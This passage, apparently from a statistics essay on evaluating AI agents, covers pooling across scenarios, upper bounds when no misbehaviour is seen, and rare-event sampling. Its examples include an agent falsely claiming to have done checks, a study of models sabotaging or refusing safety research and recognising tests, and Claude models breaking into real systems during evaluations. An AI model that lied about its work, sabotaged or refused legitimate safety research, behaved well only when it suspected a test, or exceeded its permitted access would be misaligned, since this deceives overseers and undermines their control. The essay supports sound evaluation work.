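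### Adding systems and sources

The beta-binomial model treats all scenarios as equally related, but two payroll scenarios from one template probably have more in common than a payroll scenario and a customs form. The evaluator may also have results for other agents on the same scenarios. A multilevel regression model can use both kinds of information. It works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, and adds up a contribution from each level:

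log-odds of p = baseline + system + source + scenario.

The contributions at each level come from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation that the analyst estimates from the data. Like κ before, each standard deviation controls how strongly the members of its level are pulled together, and a smaller one pulls them more. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a rate of 10%. If a template adds 1, the rate for its scenarios becomes 23%, and if one of those scenarios adds another 1, its rate becomes 45%. A scenario with no lies in three episodes can then get an above-average estimate because lies were common in other scenarios from its template, or because other agents lied in it.

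Luettgau and colleagues apply multilevel models to several sets of results. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated accuracy of 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reading questions. A plain average over all answers mostly reflects the more numerous reading questions, whereas the multilevel model's estimate of overall performance is midway between the two fields. The multilevel estimate is preferable only if coding and reading matter equally.

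In an example closer to agent testing, four models attempted GAIA's 165 tasks at various levels of reasoning effort, with ten repeats per task, giving 11,650 observations. On most tasks the models either always succeeded or always failed, which resembles pattern B. A beta-binomial regression scored better than an ordinary binomial one on an estimate of how well each would predict new data. A Beta distribution suits these all-or-nothing results because it can peak at both 0 and 1 when κ is small. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the beta-binomial model for agent evaluations in general.

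The priors in these regressions should be checked as carefully as the prior on κ. In the example with coding and reading questions, the prior for the standard deviation between fields favours values around 0.1 or less on the log-odds scale. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors mildly informative, and with 8,025 answers the data easily override this one. The same prior would be a strong assumption for the office agent's scenarios. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and a typical rate of 10%, about 95% of scenarios would have rates between 8.4% and 11.9%.

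Luettgau and colleagues also suggest treating two systems as equivalent when one's credible interval falls entirely inside the other's. This is risky with sparse data. Suppose one agent lies in 1 of 3 episodes and another in 30 of 60. With uniform priors, their intervals are 7–81% and 38–62%, so they would count as equivalent, although the first agent's rate could still be 10%.

In NIST's work, Keller and colleagues borrowed across systems by fitting a multilevel regression to the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The regression's estimates of accuracy over the wider population of questions were similar to simple averages, but had narrower intervals. It also estimated how hard each question was. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, chemistry was particularly hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels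 were only weakly related to the models' results.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. NIST points out that the regression provides some ways to check them, and that it gives correct estimates when well specified. Twenty-two systems answering the same questions provide plenty of data for these checks, but one agent, 20 scenarios and four templates would provide very little, and the estimated difference between templates would depend heavily on the prior chosen for it.

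### Grouping scenarios by wording

If scenarios have no source labels, the evaluator can group them by how similar their text is. Llewellyn and colleagues use a program to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. Their model groups prompts with similar embeddings and treats the number of groups as unknown. It pools data completely within each group, so all the group's prompts share one rate, but does not pool between groups, whose rates have independent uniform priors.

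The model was tested on four benchmarks from Garak, a collection of security tests, with 25 runs per prompt. The two language models, Pythia and Mamba, each had 2.8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. On held-out data, grouping reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73%. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

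Grouping can also change the estimate. For Mamba on one benchmark, the plain average was 31%, with an interval of 22% to 40%. With grouping, the average was 26%, with an interval of 24% to 28%. The average fell because every group counts equally, so a large family of near-copies has no more influence than a single unusual prompt. The interval narrowed even though there were fewer independent prompts, probably because the model averages the rates of the groups in the benchmark without adding uncertainty for other groups that the benchmark's makers could have included. The interval applies only to this fixed set of groups, not to the wider population.

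Assuming that all scenarios in a group share one rate is dangerous when measuring misbehaviour. Suppose five payroll scenarios have nearly the same wording, but only one mentions that an auditor is away. The agent lies in all three episodes of that scenario and never in the others. The model would treat this as 3 lies in 15 episodes and estimate a lying rate of 24% for all five scenarios. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest allowing rates to vary within groups as a possible extension.

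### The worst-looking scenario

After an evaluation, people look first at the scenario with the most failures. Its observed failure rate is usually higher than its true rate, because scenarios reach the top of the list partly through bad luck.

Suppose all 20 of the evaluator's scenarios have a true lying rate of 10%. The probability of at least two lies in three episodes of a given scenario is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The probability that this happens in at least one of the 20 scenarios is 1 − 0.972²⁰, or about 43%. The evaluator would then report a rate of at least 67% for a scenario whose true rate is 10%. With 200 scenarios, this would be almost certain, and there would be an 18% chance of three lies in three episodes for at least one scenario.

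Partial pooling reduces the exaggeration. For two lies in three episodes, the estimate is 38% with a κ of 3 and 13% with a κ of 49. If the model has the right μ and κ, the estimate needs no further correction for how the evaluator picked the scenario, because the average true rate among all scenarios with that result equals the pooled estimate. But if κ is too small, the scenarios at the top of the list will still look worse than they are.

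Fresh episodes are a more dependable remedy, because they aren't affected by the luck that put the scenario on the list. If the scenario's true rate of lying is 10%, ten new episodes would contain five or more lies less than 0.2% of the time. The evaluator should report the new count separately from the three episodes that drew her attention, and keep the extra episodes out of the overall average. In pattern B, if she reran the two bad scenarios ten times each and the agent lied every time, the raw total would rise to 26 of 80, or 32.5%, without any change in the agent.

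### Can pooling hide a dangerous scenario?

Pooling corrects for bad luck by assuming that extreme scenarios are rare. This is a problem for safety evaluation, where the aim is often to find the one scenario in which the agent reliably does something harmful. If such a scenario exists, pooling will make it look safer than it is.

*Bayesian-Agent* (2026), which uses Beta priors to estimate how reliable an agent's skills are, compares the expected squared errors of raw and pooled estimates. Pooling reduces chance variation but adds a bias towards the prior, so the raw share can be better when the true rate is near 0 or 1. For a scenario with true rate p, the two errors are

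raw: p(1 − p)/m

pooled: [m × p(1 − p) + κ²(p − μ)²]/(m + κ)².

With three episodes, a μ of 10% and a κ of 3, pooling is more accurate for true rates between about 1% and 59%. With a κ of 49, the range is about 2% to 40%. Most scenarios probably lie within these ranges, so pooling gives better estimates on the whole, but it does worse on scenarios with higher rates, which worry people most.

The problem can persist even when the model's predictions are checked. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with five tasks, fitted models with and without pooling and chose a pooled one by cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts observations left out of the fit. This is a sensible way to choose a model for average performance. But if 19 scenarios are ordinary and one is dangerous, the score depends mostly on the ordinary ones, and the model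 with the best score can still badly underestimate the dangerous one.

A better response is to change the shape of the prior. A Beta distribution with a mean of 10% and a κ of 3 puts only about one scenario in 3,000 above a rate of 90%, and a κ of 49 makes such a scenario practically impossible. With a κ of 49, even 13 lies in 13 episodes would give an estimate of 29%. The evaluator can use a *mixture prior*, which allows for a second kind of scenario. For example, she could assume that 98% of scenarios follow the Beta distribution with a κ of 49, and that the other 2% have rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

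| False claims | Beta prior, κ = 49 | Mixture prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 9% | 9% |
| 1 of 3 | 11% | 12% |
| 2 of 3 | 13% | 20% |
| 3 of 3 | 15% | 65% |
| 13 of 13 | 29% | 93% |

The mixture prior barely changes the estimates for ordinary scenarios, but an unusual scenario now explains three lies in three episodes better than bad luck does. In regression models, a prior with *heavier tails*, which assigns more probability to extreme rates, has a similar effect. Analysts often get heavier tails by replacing the normal distribution with a t distribution.

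The 2% is itself an assumption. If the evaluator lowered it to 0.2%, the estimate for three lies in three would fall from 65% to 31%. Her 20 scenarios provide little evidence about which figure is right. Adding more scenarios helps only up to a point, because three episodes per scenario can determine only the first three moments of the distribution of lying rates across scenarios. The mixture prior makes it possible to detect an extreme scenario, but how quickly still depends on the evaluator's judgement.

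The evaluator can avoid much of this dependence by treating a pooled estimate as a reason to investigate further, not as a final verdict. If the model lied in all three episodes of a scenario, the evaluator can run about ten more, after which the raw count matters far more than any reasonable prior. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) automates part of this, using a pilot and a beta-binomial model to decide which tasks should get more runs. Reading the three original episodes takes even less effort and may reveal a common trigger, which a count can't show.

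She should also publish the raw counts for every scenario next to the pooled estimates. A reader who sees only "15%" would assume the scenario is unremarkable. If the entry is "15% (3 of 3 episodes)", the reader knows that the agent has never behaved well there and can ask what the evaluator assumed to get such a low figure.

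## What does it show when no misbehaviour was seen?

Suppose the developer modifies the office agent, and the evaluator runs her 20 scenarios three times each on the new version. This time the grader finds no false claims in any of the 60 episodes. An agent that lies occasionally could also produce 60 clean episodes, so this result doesn't show that the new agent never lies. But the evaluator can work out how often the agent would have to lie for 60 clean episodes to be unlikely.

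### The rule of three

If the episodes are independent and each has probability P of a false claim, the probability that all n are clean is (1 − P)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − P)ⁿ = 0.05, so P = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 60 clean episodes, the bound is 4.9%. When P is small, ln(1 − P) is close to −P, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed it in a medical journal in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. The paper restricts the rule to samples of more than 30 patients, because the approximation is too high in smaller ones.

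The same formula applies to any event that has not yet occurred. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to bound how often a language model might still answer a question correctly after several failures in a row. These exact bounds also apply to misbehaviour.

| Clean episodes | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 4.7% |

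Doubling the number of episodes only about halves the bound. To lower it to one in a million, the evaluator would need almost three million clean episodes, unless she used sampling methods designed to find rare behaviour. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of about $1.84 per episode, that would cost $5.5 million. A single false claim would raise the number needed to about 4.7 million episodes.

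*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that a rate above the bound would have produced a clean record at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. The one-sided bound for 0 of 60 is 4.9%. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval ends at 6.0% because it reserves half of its 5% error for a lower limit, which is unnecessary when no misbehaviour was seen.

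Adding such bounds together exaggerates the risk. Suppose the evaluator tests for ten kinds of misconduct, with 60 separate clean episodes for each. The ten bounds add up to 49%, but if the true rates added up to more than 5%, there would be less than a 5% chance of all 600 episodes being clean. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its pessimism compounds in this way. The rule is suitable for a single claim, but its bounds are a poor input to further calculations.

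### Sixty observations or twenty?

The 4.9% bound assumes that the 60 episodes are independent. If episodes of the same scenario always agree, the 60 count as only 20, and the bound for the wider population rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. Under the beta-binomial model, the bound is 5.4% for an intraclass correlation of 0.1 and 7.9% for 0.5.

She can't tell from clean data which of these bounds applies, because there are no false claims to be scattered or bunched. M_between and M_within are both zero, so the formula for the correlation gives zero divided by zero. An agent that lies 2% of the time in every scenario has a 30% chance of producing this clean record. An agent that always lies in 6% of scenarios and never in the rest has a 29% chance. The second agent lies three times as often on average, but her results fit both almost equally well.

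The safer figure to publish is 13.9%, unless she can use a correlation from earlier tests of similar behaviour. Even that figure assumes the scenarios are independent. If they came from four templates, and all scenarios from the same template produced the same behaviour, the upper bound would be 53%.

The upper bound of 4.9% on the average misbehaviour rate across these 20 scenarios holds however much their rates differ, provided that episode outcomes are independent within each scenario. This is because, for any given average rate, seeing no misbehaviour is most likely when every scenario has the same rate. For any one scenario, three episodes without misbehaviour give an upper bound of 63%.

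Mistakes by the grader raise all these figures. If the grader catches 80% of false claims and raises no false alarms, the 4.9% bound applies to the flagged rate, and the bound on the true rate is 4.9/0.8, or about 6.1%. If it catches only 20%, the bound is 24%. Repeated episodes can help even when the agent always acts the same way, because they give the grader more chances to catch a false claim. If the grader has an independent 20% chance of missing each one, it misses all three in a scenario less than 1% of the time, and the 13.9% bound rises only to 14.0%. If it misses the same kind of false claim every time, the bound rises to 17.4%.

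### What the prior contributes

When no misbehaviour was seen, a Bayesian estimate of its rate depends heavily on the prior. With a uniform prior, the updated distribution after 60 clean episodes is Beta(1, 61), which gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 4.8%, nearly the same as the classical bound. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is another common choice for an analyst who claims to know nothing. It puts more weight near 0 and 1, and gives a bound of 3.1%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that such conflicts between supposedly neutral priors are a reason to put real knowledge into the prior. It also recommends using the full updated distribution in later decisions instead of a deliberately cautious bound.

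All the priors so far give no probability to a rate of exactly zero. An evaluator who thinks the developer's change may have removed the behaviour altogether might put some probability on zero. The results then depend on that probability and on which rates she considers plausible if the behaviour remains.

| Prior | Probability of a rate of exactly zero, after 60 clean episodes | 95% upper bound |
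|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 100% | 0% | 4.8% |
| 10% on zero, the rest uniform from 0 to 100% | 87% | 1.5% |
| 50% on zero, the rest uniform from 0 to 100% | 98% | 0% |
| 50% on zero, the rest uniform from 0 to 1% | 57% | 0.8% |

The last two rows both start from a 50% belief that the agent never lies, but the third row ends at 98% and the last at 57%. The third row assumes that an agent that does lie mostly has a high rate, such as 30% or 70%, which 60 clean episodes easily rule out. The last row assumes a rate below 1%, and an agent with such a rate would probably have produced a clean record anyway. Sixty clean episodes are therefore good evidence against frequent lying but barely distinguish rare lying from none. An evaluator who reports a 98% chance that her agent never lies is relying mostly on her assumption that a faulty agent would lie often.

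### Can testing certify a very low rate?

Engineers faced this problem earlier with aircraft software. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. The requirement is reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But by the rule of three, demonstrating it would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

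Finding and repairing faults doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose faults were repaired as they appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also introduce new faults, so a clean record from before a repair is only partial evidence about the repaired system. Similarly, the change that stopped the false claims in the office evaluator's 20 scenarios may have caused other problems elsewhere.

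They attribute the limit to a lack of information, which better statistical models can't overcome. Other evidence, such as good engineering practice, raises the reliability one can demonstrate, but in their view not nearly enough for requirements this strict.

Later work on *conservative Bayesian inference* aims to use that other evidence as fully as possible. An assessor rarely knows enough to specify a whole prior, but she may be able to defend a single statement about the failure rate, such as 80% confidence that it is below one in a thousand. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

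Suppose the office evaluator is 75% confident before testing that the agent's rate is at most 0.1%, and she wants to claim that it is at most 1%. The least favourable prior puts 75% of its weight at exactly 0.1% and 25% just above 1%, because clean episodes do least to separate these two values. After n clean and independent episodes, her confidence in the claim is at least

0.75 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.75 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.25 × 0.99ⁿ).

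After 60 episodes, her confidence has risen from 75% to 84%. She needs 204 episodes to reach 95%, compared with 299 for the classical bound. If she had started with 90% confidence, 83 episodes would be enough.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes the same point about self-driving cars, that fairly high prior confidence could make the required failure-free testing feasible. The reduction in testing comes from the prior, so someone has to justify the 90%. Earlier versions of the system are one possible source of evidence for it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for carrying evidence across a change to the system, under stated assumptions about improvement. It also describes staged deployment, in which developers limit exposure at first and expand it as safe operation accumulates,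 so they need less evidence before first use.

A long clean record is weaker evidence of reliability when the tests may not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model an assessor who thinks that test results may be positively correlated. In one example, she is 75% confident before testing that the system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and she wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. Her confidence in this claim first rises and then falls as clean tests accumulate. Even a fairly reliable system should eventually fail, so a very long clean record begins to suggest that the tests were all easy or that the checks were missing failures.

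The decline doesn't occur if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults, but her confidence still levels off. With a 70% prior probability of no faults and a 10% probability of positive correlation, no number of tests can guarantee her more than about 87.5% confidence. A few isolated failures can then raise her confidence more than a perfect record would, because they rule out perfect correlation. For the office agent, one lie in three episodes would similarly show that episodes of that scenario can turn out differently.

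Salako and Zhao consider it plausible that a simple safety system for a nuclear reactor has no faults, but not that the machine-learning software in a self-driving car has none. A language-model agent seems more like the car's software, so it is hard to defend a prior that puts much weight on a misbehaviour rate of exactly zero.

### A search for sabotage

AISI faced these problems when it tested whether AI models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) covers Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and was given a task, such as producing training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. The scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, the type of work, whether the model being changed was the assistant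 itself, and whether a user was present. Another language model simulated the user and the results of tool calls.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. A language-model grader flagged a small share of episodes. People reviewed some of these and judged every one they reviewed to be a false alarm, mostly because the model had a reasonable justification for doing the task imperfectly. Without a real example of sabotage, the researchers found it hard to tune the grader. To measure how much sabotage a grader misses, evaluators need misbehaving episodes from another source, such as ones they write themselves.

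Refusals make the result harder to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined to help with safety research, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often. A model that refuses has not sabotaged the task, but we learn little from the episode about what it would do if it accepted. Refusals depended mainly on the purpose of the research, and the models objected particularly to work that reduced a model's autonomy. These are the tasks where a model seems most likely to have a motive for sabotage, so leaving them out could remove the most informative episodes.

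The published results are rates, without the total number of episodes, so calculating a bound requires assuming a total. Suppose one model completed ten episodes in each of 30 scenarios.

| Assumption | Clean observations | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes count and are independent | 300 | 1.0% |
| The model refused half, spread evenly | 150 | 2.0% |
| The model refused every episode of 15 scenarios, and episodes of the others always agree | 15 | 18.1% |

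The simulated user could return to an earlier point and try a different approach, for instance after a refusal, so one episode could have several branches. Counting each branch as a separate episode would make the bound look tighter than it is. Souly and colleagues avoid this by reporting the share of episodes flagged in at least one branch.

None of these bounds covers a model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* warns that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when it is confident of success. If so, running more episodes of the same scenarios would lower the bound without making sabotage in real use less likely.

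### None found and none happened

An evaluator who reports "none found" may have missed misbehaviour that happened. By 30 July 2026, for example, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts (logs of episodes) for unauthorised access to outside systems. The transcripts came from cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which models had broken into real systems. But the scan had left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January.

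No bound calculated from the 141,000 transcripts, and no better grading of them, could have revealed an incident that lay outside the sample.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Most of the 481 million episodes probably gave the model no opportunity to break into a real system, just as a refused task gives it no opportunity for sabotage. Counting them all as trials without a further incident would give an upper bound of about six in a billion on the rate of such incidents, but for this reason the bound would mean little.

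It is more useful to ask how many incidents the wider search could have missed. If it had an independent 80% chance of catching each incident, it would miss both of two remaining incidents only 4% of the time. If the chance were 50%, it would miss all of four remaining incidents about 6% of the time. The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than any that remain.

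Searching old transcripts also can't show how a model would act in a situation no one has tested. Anthropic reports that its pre-release tests did not reveal behaviour this severe. Those tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

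## How can behaviour too rare for the sample be estimated?

Sixty independent episodes without a false claim put an upper bound of 4.9% on the modified office agent's rate of false claims. If customers will have it prepare a million documents, a rate of one in a thousand would produce about a thousand false claims, while a rate of one in a million would produce about one. The developer needs to know which rate is closer to the truth, and running more episodes is a slow way to find out.

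For n independent episodes and a true rate p, dividing the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) by p gives the relative error, which for small p is

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

If an AI misbehaves at a rate p, an evaluator who runs n episodes can expect to see np misbehaving ones, and the precision of the estimate depends on that number. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 misbehaving episodes, which means running about 100,000 episodes if the rate is one in a thousand. Even an estimate that is within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time requires about 3/p episodes, because with fewer the estimate would be zero more than 5% of the time. For a rate of one in 100,000, that is about 300,000 episodes, which would cost about $550,000 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost per episode.

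*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in a random sample. It tests them on small language models that always choose the most probable next token, so only the input is random. One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for the bias the search introduces. The other fits a distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolates to the rare output. Both groups gave better estimates than plain sampling, and the search methods did better than the extrapolation methods.

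The office agent's lies may be rare because it reliably lies about only a few documents, or because it lies about any document only once in many runs. Most methods developed since 2024 address only one of these cases.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deal with differences between inputs. They give each query an *elicitation probability*, the probability that a response to it shows the behaviour. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest values, so they measure how fast the highest values grow as the sample gets larger. With 1,000 queries, they compare the lowest elicitation probability in the top 1% with the lowest in the top 0.1%. From that growth they predict the level that about one query in 100,000 would reach.

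Suppose the top-1% level is 0.01% and the top-0.1% level is 0.1%. The simplest forecast is that the level will keep growing tenfold with each tenfold step in rarity, to 1% and then 10%, but this rule soon predicts probabilities above 100%. A straight line on the scale −ln(−ln p) always keeps probabilities below 100%, and here it predicts 0.6% and then 2.1%. Both rules fit the two measured levels exactly, yet their forecasts for 100,000 queries differ by a factor of five. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that Jones and colleagues use, narrows the choice by describing the shapes that the tails of many distributions approach. However, 1,000 queries may not reach far enough into the tail for those shapes to apply.

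Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger samples. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tests used production models, Claude 3 and 3.5.

The forecast can be badly wrong if the model responds differently to a rare kind of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the behaviour. A sample of 900 has a 91% chance of containing no such query, and the phrase's effect can't be inferred from the growth among ordinary queries. Among 90,000 queries, about nine would contain the phrase.

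The method also needs accurate elicitation probabilities, which three episodes per scenario can't supply. The scenarios with the most lies would rank highest partly by chance, so the forecast would extrapolate from rates that tend to be too high.

### Sampling from an altered model

*Importance sampling* can measure a small rate within one scenario. The evaluator alters the model so that it misbehaves more often, runs the altered model, and gives each episode y a weight:

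w(y) = (probability of y under the original model) / (probability of y under the altered model).

With xᵢ equal to 1 if episode i shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate for the original model is

(1/n) × Σ w(yᵢ)xᵢ.

An episode that the altered model produces 500 times as often as the original does counts for 1/500 as much. The estimate is therefore right on average, as long as the altered model can produce every misbehaving episode that the original can.

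Suppose the original office agent lies about the payroll check in 0.1% of episodes, inventing a log entry in 0.08% and citing a colleague who never did the check in 0.02%. An altered agent tells these lies in 40% and 10% of episodes. Each kind of lie then has a weight of 0.002, which is its original rate divided by its altered rate. If 30 of 60 episodes from the altered agent contain a lie, the estimate for the original agent is 30 × 0.002/60, or 0.1%. The relative error is about 13%, and plain sampling would need about 60,000 episodes to match it.

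Now suppose the alteration mostly promotes the less common lie, so that the agent cites a colleague in 49.99% of episodes and invents a log entry in 0.01%. The weights are now 0.0004 for citing a colleague and 8 for inventing a log entry. In 99.4% of evaluations, none of the 60 episodes contains an invented log entry, and the estimate is about 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate. Every lie in the sample then has the same weight, so the weights don't reveal the error. In the other 0.6% of evaluations, a single invented log entry pushes the estimate above 13%. The average over many evaluations is still correct, but the variance is more than six times that of plain sampling.

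Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If the altered model shows the behaviour with probability r, the squared relative error of the estimate is

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where D measures how far the altered model distorts the mix of misbehaving episodes. In the first example r is 0.5 and D is zero, so the bracket is 1. In the second r is still 0.5, but D is about 3,200 and the bracket is about 6,400. Raising r alone is therefore not enough, and an evaluator can't measure D reliably, because the episodes that contribute most to it are those the altered model rarely produces.

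Dorman and colleagues avoid training an altered model by multiplying each output's probability by a factor that depends exponentially on a chosen score, such as how hard the text is to read. To sample from the resulting distribution, they repeatedly cut an output short, have the model generate a new ending, and accept or reject the new version. They then combine samples taken with different strengths of the factor. They demonstrated this on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that generates children's stories. In a later comparison by Yang and colleagues, the method was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

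### Altering the model step by step

Yang and colleagues build the altered model by changing the original's parameters in many small steps. At each step they sample from the current version and adjust it to make the event more likely, with a penalty for departing from the original. If the importance weights become too uneven, they strengthen the penalty. When training ends, they draw a fresh sample for the estimate.

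The tests covered 319 events and used GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most events, a particular token had to appear somewhere in an output of at most 50 tokens. Others required several words at once, or text that a simple classifier rated as profane. The rarest events had a probability of about one in a billion.

Plain sampling can't check such small probabilities. For single tokens, Yang and colleagues instead used the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token. At each step of ordinary outputs, they took the probability that the target token would appear next for the first time, and they added these up. Every output contributes to the reference value, even if the token never appears. For the rarest events, the relative standard errors of these reference values were only 0.7% and 1.3% on the two models.

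For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. Training the altered model took another 38,400 outputs per event, and including this training, the method was about 950 times as efficient as plain sampling. With 128 samples after training, roughly one estimate in twenty was still wrong by a factor of 15 or more.

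The method requires training, which makes it wasteful for events that aren't very rare. The results below are for GPT-2 Small producing three given words in a given order within ten tokens, again to within a factor of ten.

| Words, in order | Rate | Plain samples | Samples from altered model | Gain, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 0.26% | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02× |
| the, was, people | 0.010% | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4× |
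| a, the, king | 0.0030% | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4× |
| the, was, village | 0.00058% | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6× |
| the, was, connect | 0.00013% | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35× |

The method became more efficient than plain sampling only at rates of a few in 100,000. When the three words could come in any order, the largest gain was 11×, because the altered model had to cover six orders instead of one. Misconduct by an agent probably resembles this harder case, since there are many ways to falsely claim to have done a check.

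Yang and colleagues chose tokens because they could verify the answers. They note that Jones and colleagues also used the presence of keywords as a stand-in for harmful information. The evidence they cite on harmful outputs themselves concerns higher rates. At probabilities around one in 10,000, an earlier method by Angell and colleagues, which shifts a model's internal activations, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

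### Copying promising partial outputs

*Splitting* leaves the model unchanged but, partway through the run, makes extra copies of the episodes that look likely to produce the behaviour. Suppose the office evaluator starts 60 episodes, each with a weight of 1/60, and pauses them halfway. In three of them, the agent has started looking for ways around the payroll check. She draws 30 copies from these three and keeps 30 of the other 57. The three suspicious episodes had a total weight of 5%, so each of their copies gets 5%/30, or 0.17%. Each remaining ordinary episode gets 95%/30, or 3.2%. If 6 of the suspicious copies end in a lie and no ordinary episode does, the estimated rate is 6 × 0.17%, or 1%.

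If an agent in the suspicious state lies 20% of the time and other agents never do, this lowers the relative error from about 128% to about 70%. Plain sampling would need more than three times as many episodes for the same precision. The error stays large because all 30 suspicious copies come from three originals.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply this idea to text. At set points they sort the partial outputs into groups, give each group about the same number of copies, and divide the group's weight among its copies. They prove that the estimate is unbiased for any choice of groups, but a poor choice can make it much noisier. A toxicity score is not very informative for the first few words of a story, so they first group partial outputs by the model's internal activations and switch to the score later.

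One test measured how often TinyStories-33M, another small story model, continued a given opening with toxic text. The rate was about 1.2 in 100,000, the lowest among the main results. With 14,336 samples per estimate, the best grouping was 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone and grouping at random were both less efficient than plain sampling, at 0.38 and 0.18 times its efficiency. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of a single estimate was larger than the rate.

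The reference value for this test came from 1,048,576 plain samples, about 13 of which were toxic, so its relative error is about 28% by the 1/√(np) rule. Liu and colleagues report that the average estimate from their best settings was within 1% to 5% of this reference, while two methods based on altered distributions were off by 10.5% and 34.7%. Because the reference includes so few toxic samples, these differences are weak evidence of which method is more accurate. The smaller spread of splitting's estimates is better evidence in its favour.

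They also tried to elicit harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B, which has been trained to refuse them. The reported rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, and 10,000 plain samples give an adequate reference for most of that range. On a disinformation prompt with a rate of 2.6%, estimates from 1,024 samples had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points, compared with the 0.50 expected from plain sampling. Splitting had raised the share of harmful answers only from 2.6% to 2.9%. It seemed to help with the rarest behaviour, a request about illegal goods, but that comparison is based on five repetitions.

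Splitting has an advantage when the evaluator later changes what counts as misbehaviour. Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxic text after sampling, which raised the true rate for one story opening from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. When they reused the old samples, the two methods based on altered distributions gave estimates about 60% too low, because their samples were concentrated on text that was toxic under the original definition. Splitting's estimates were off by 1% to 14%.

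### Is it worse to guess too low or too high?

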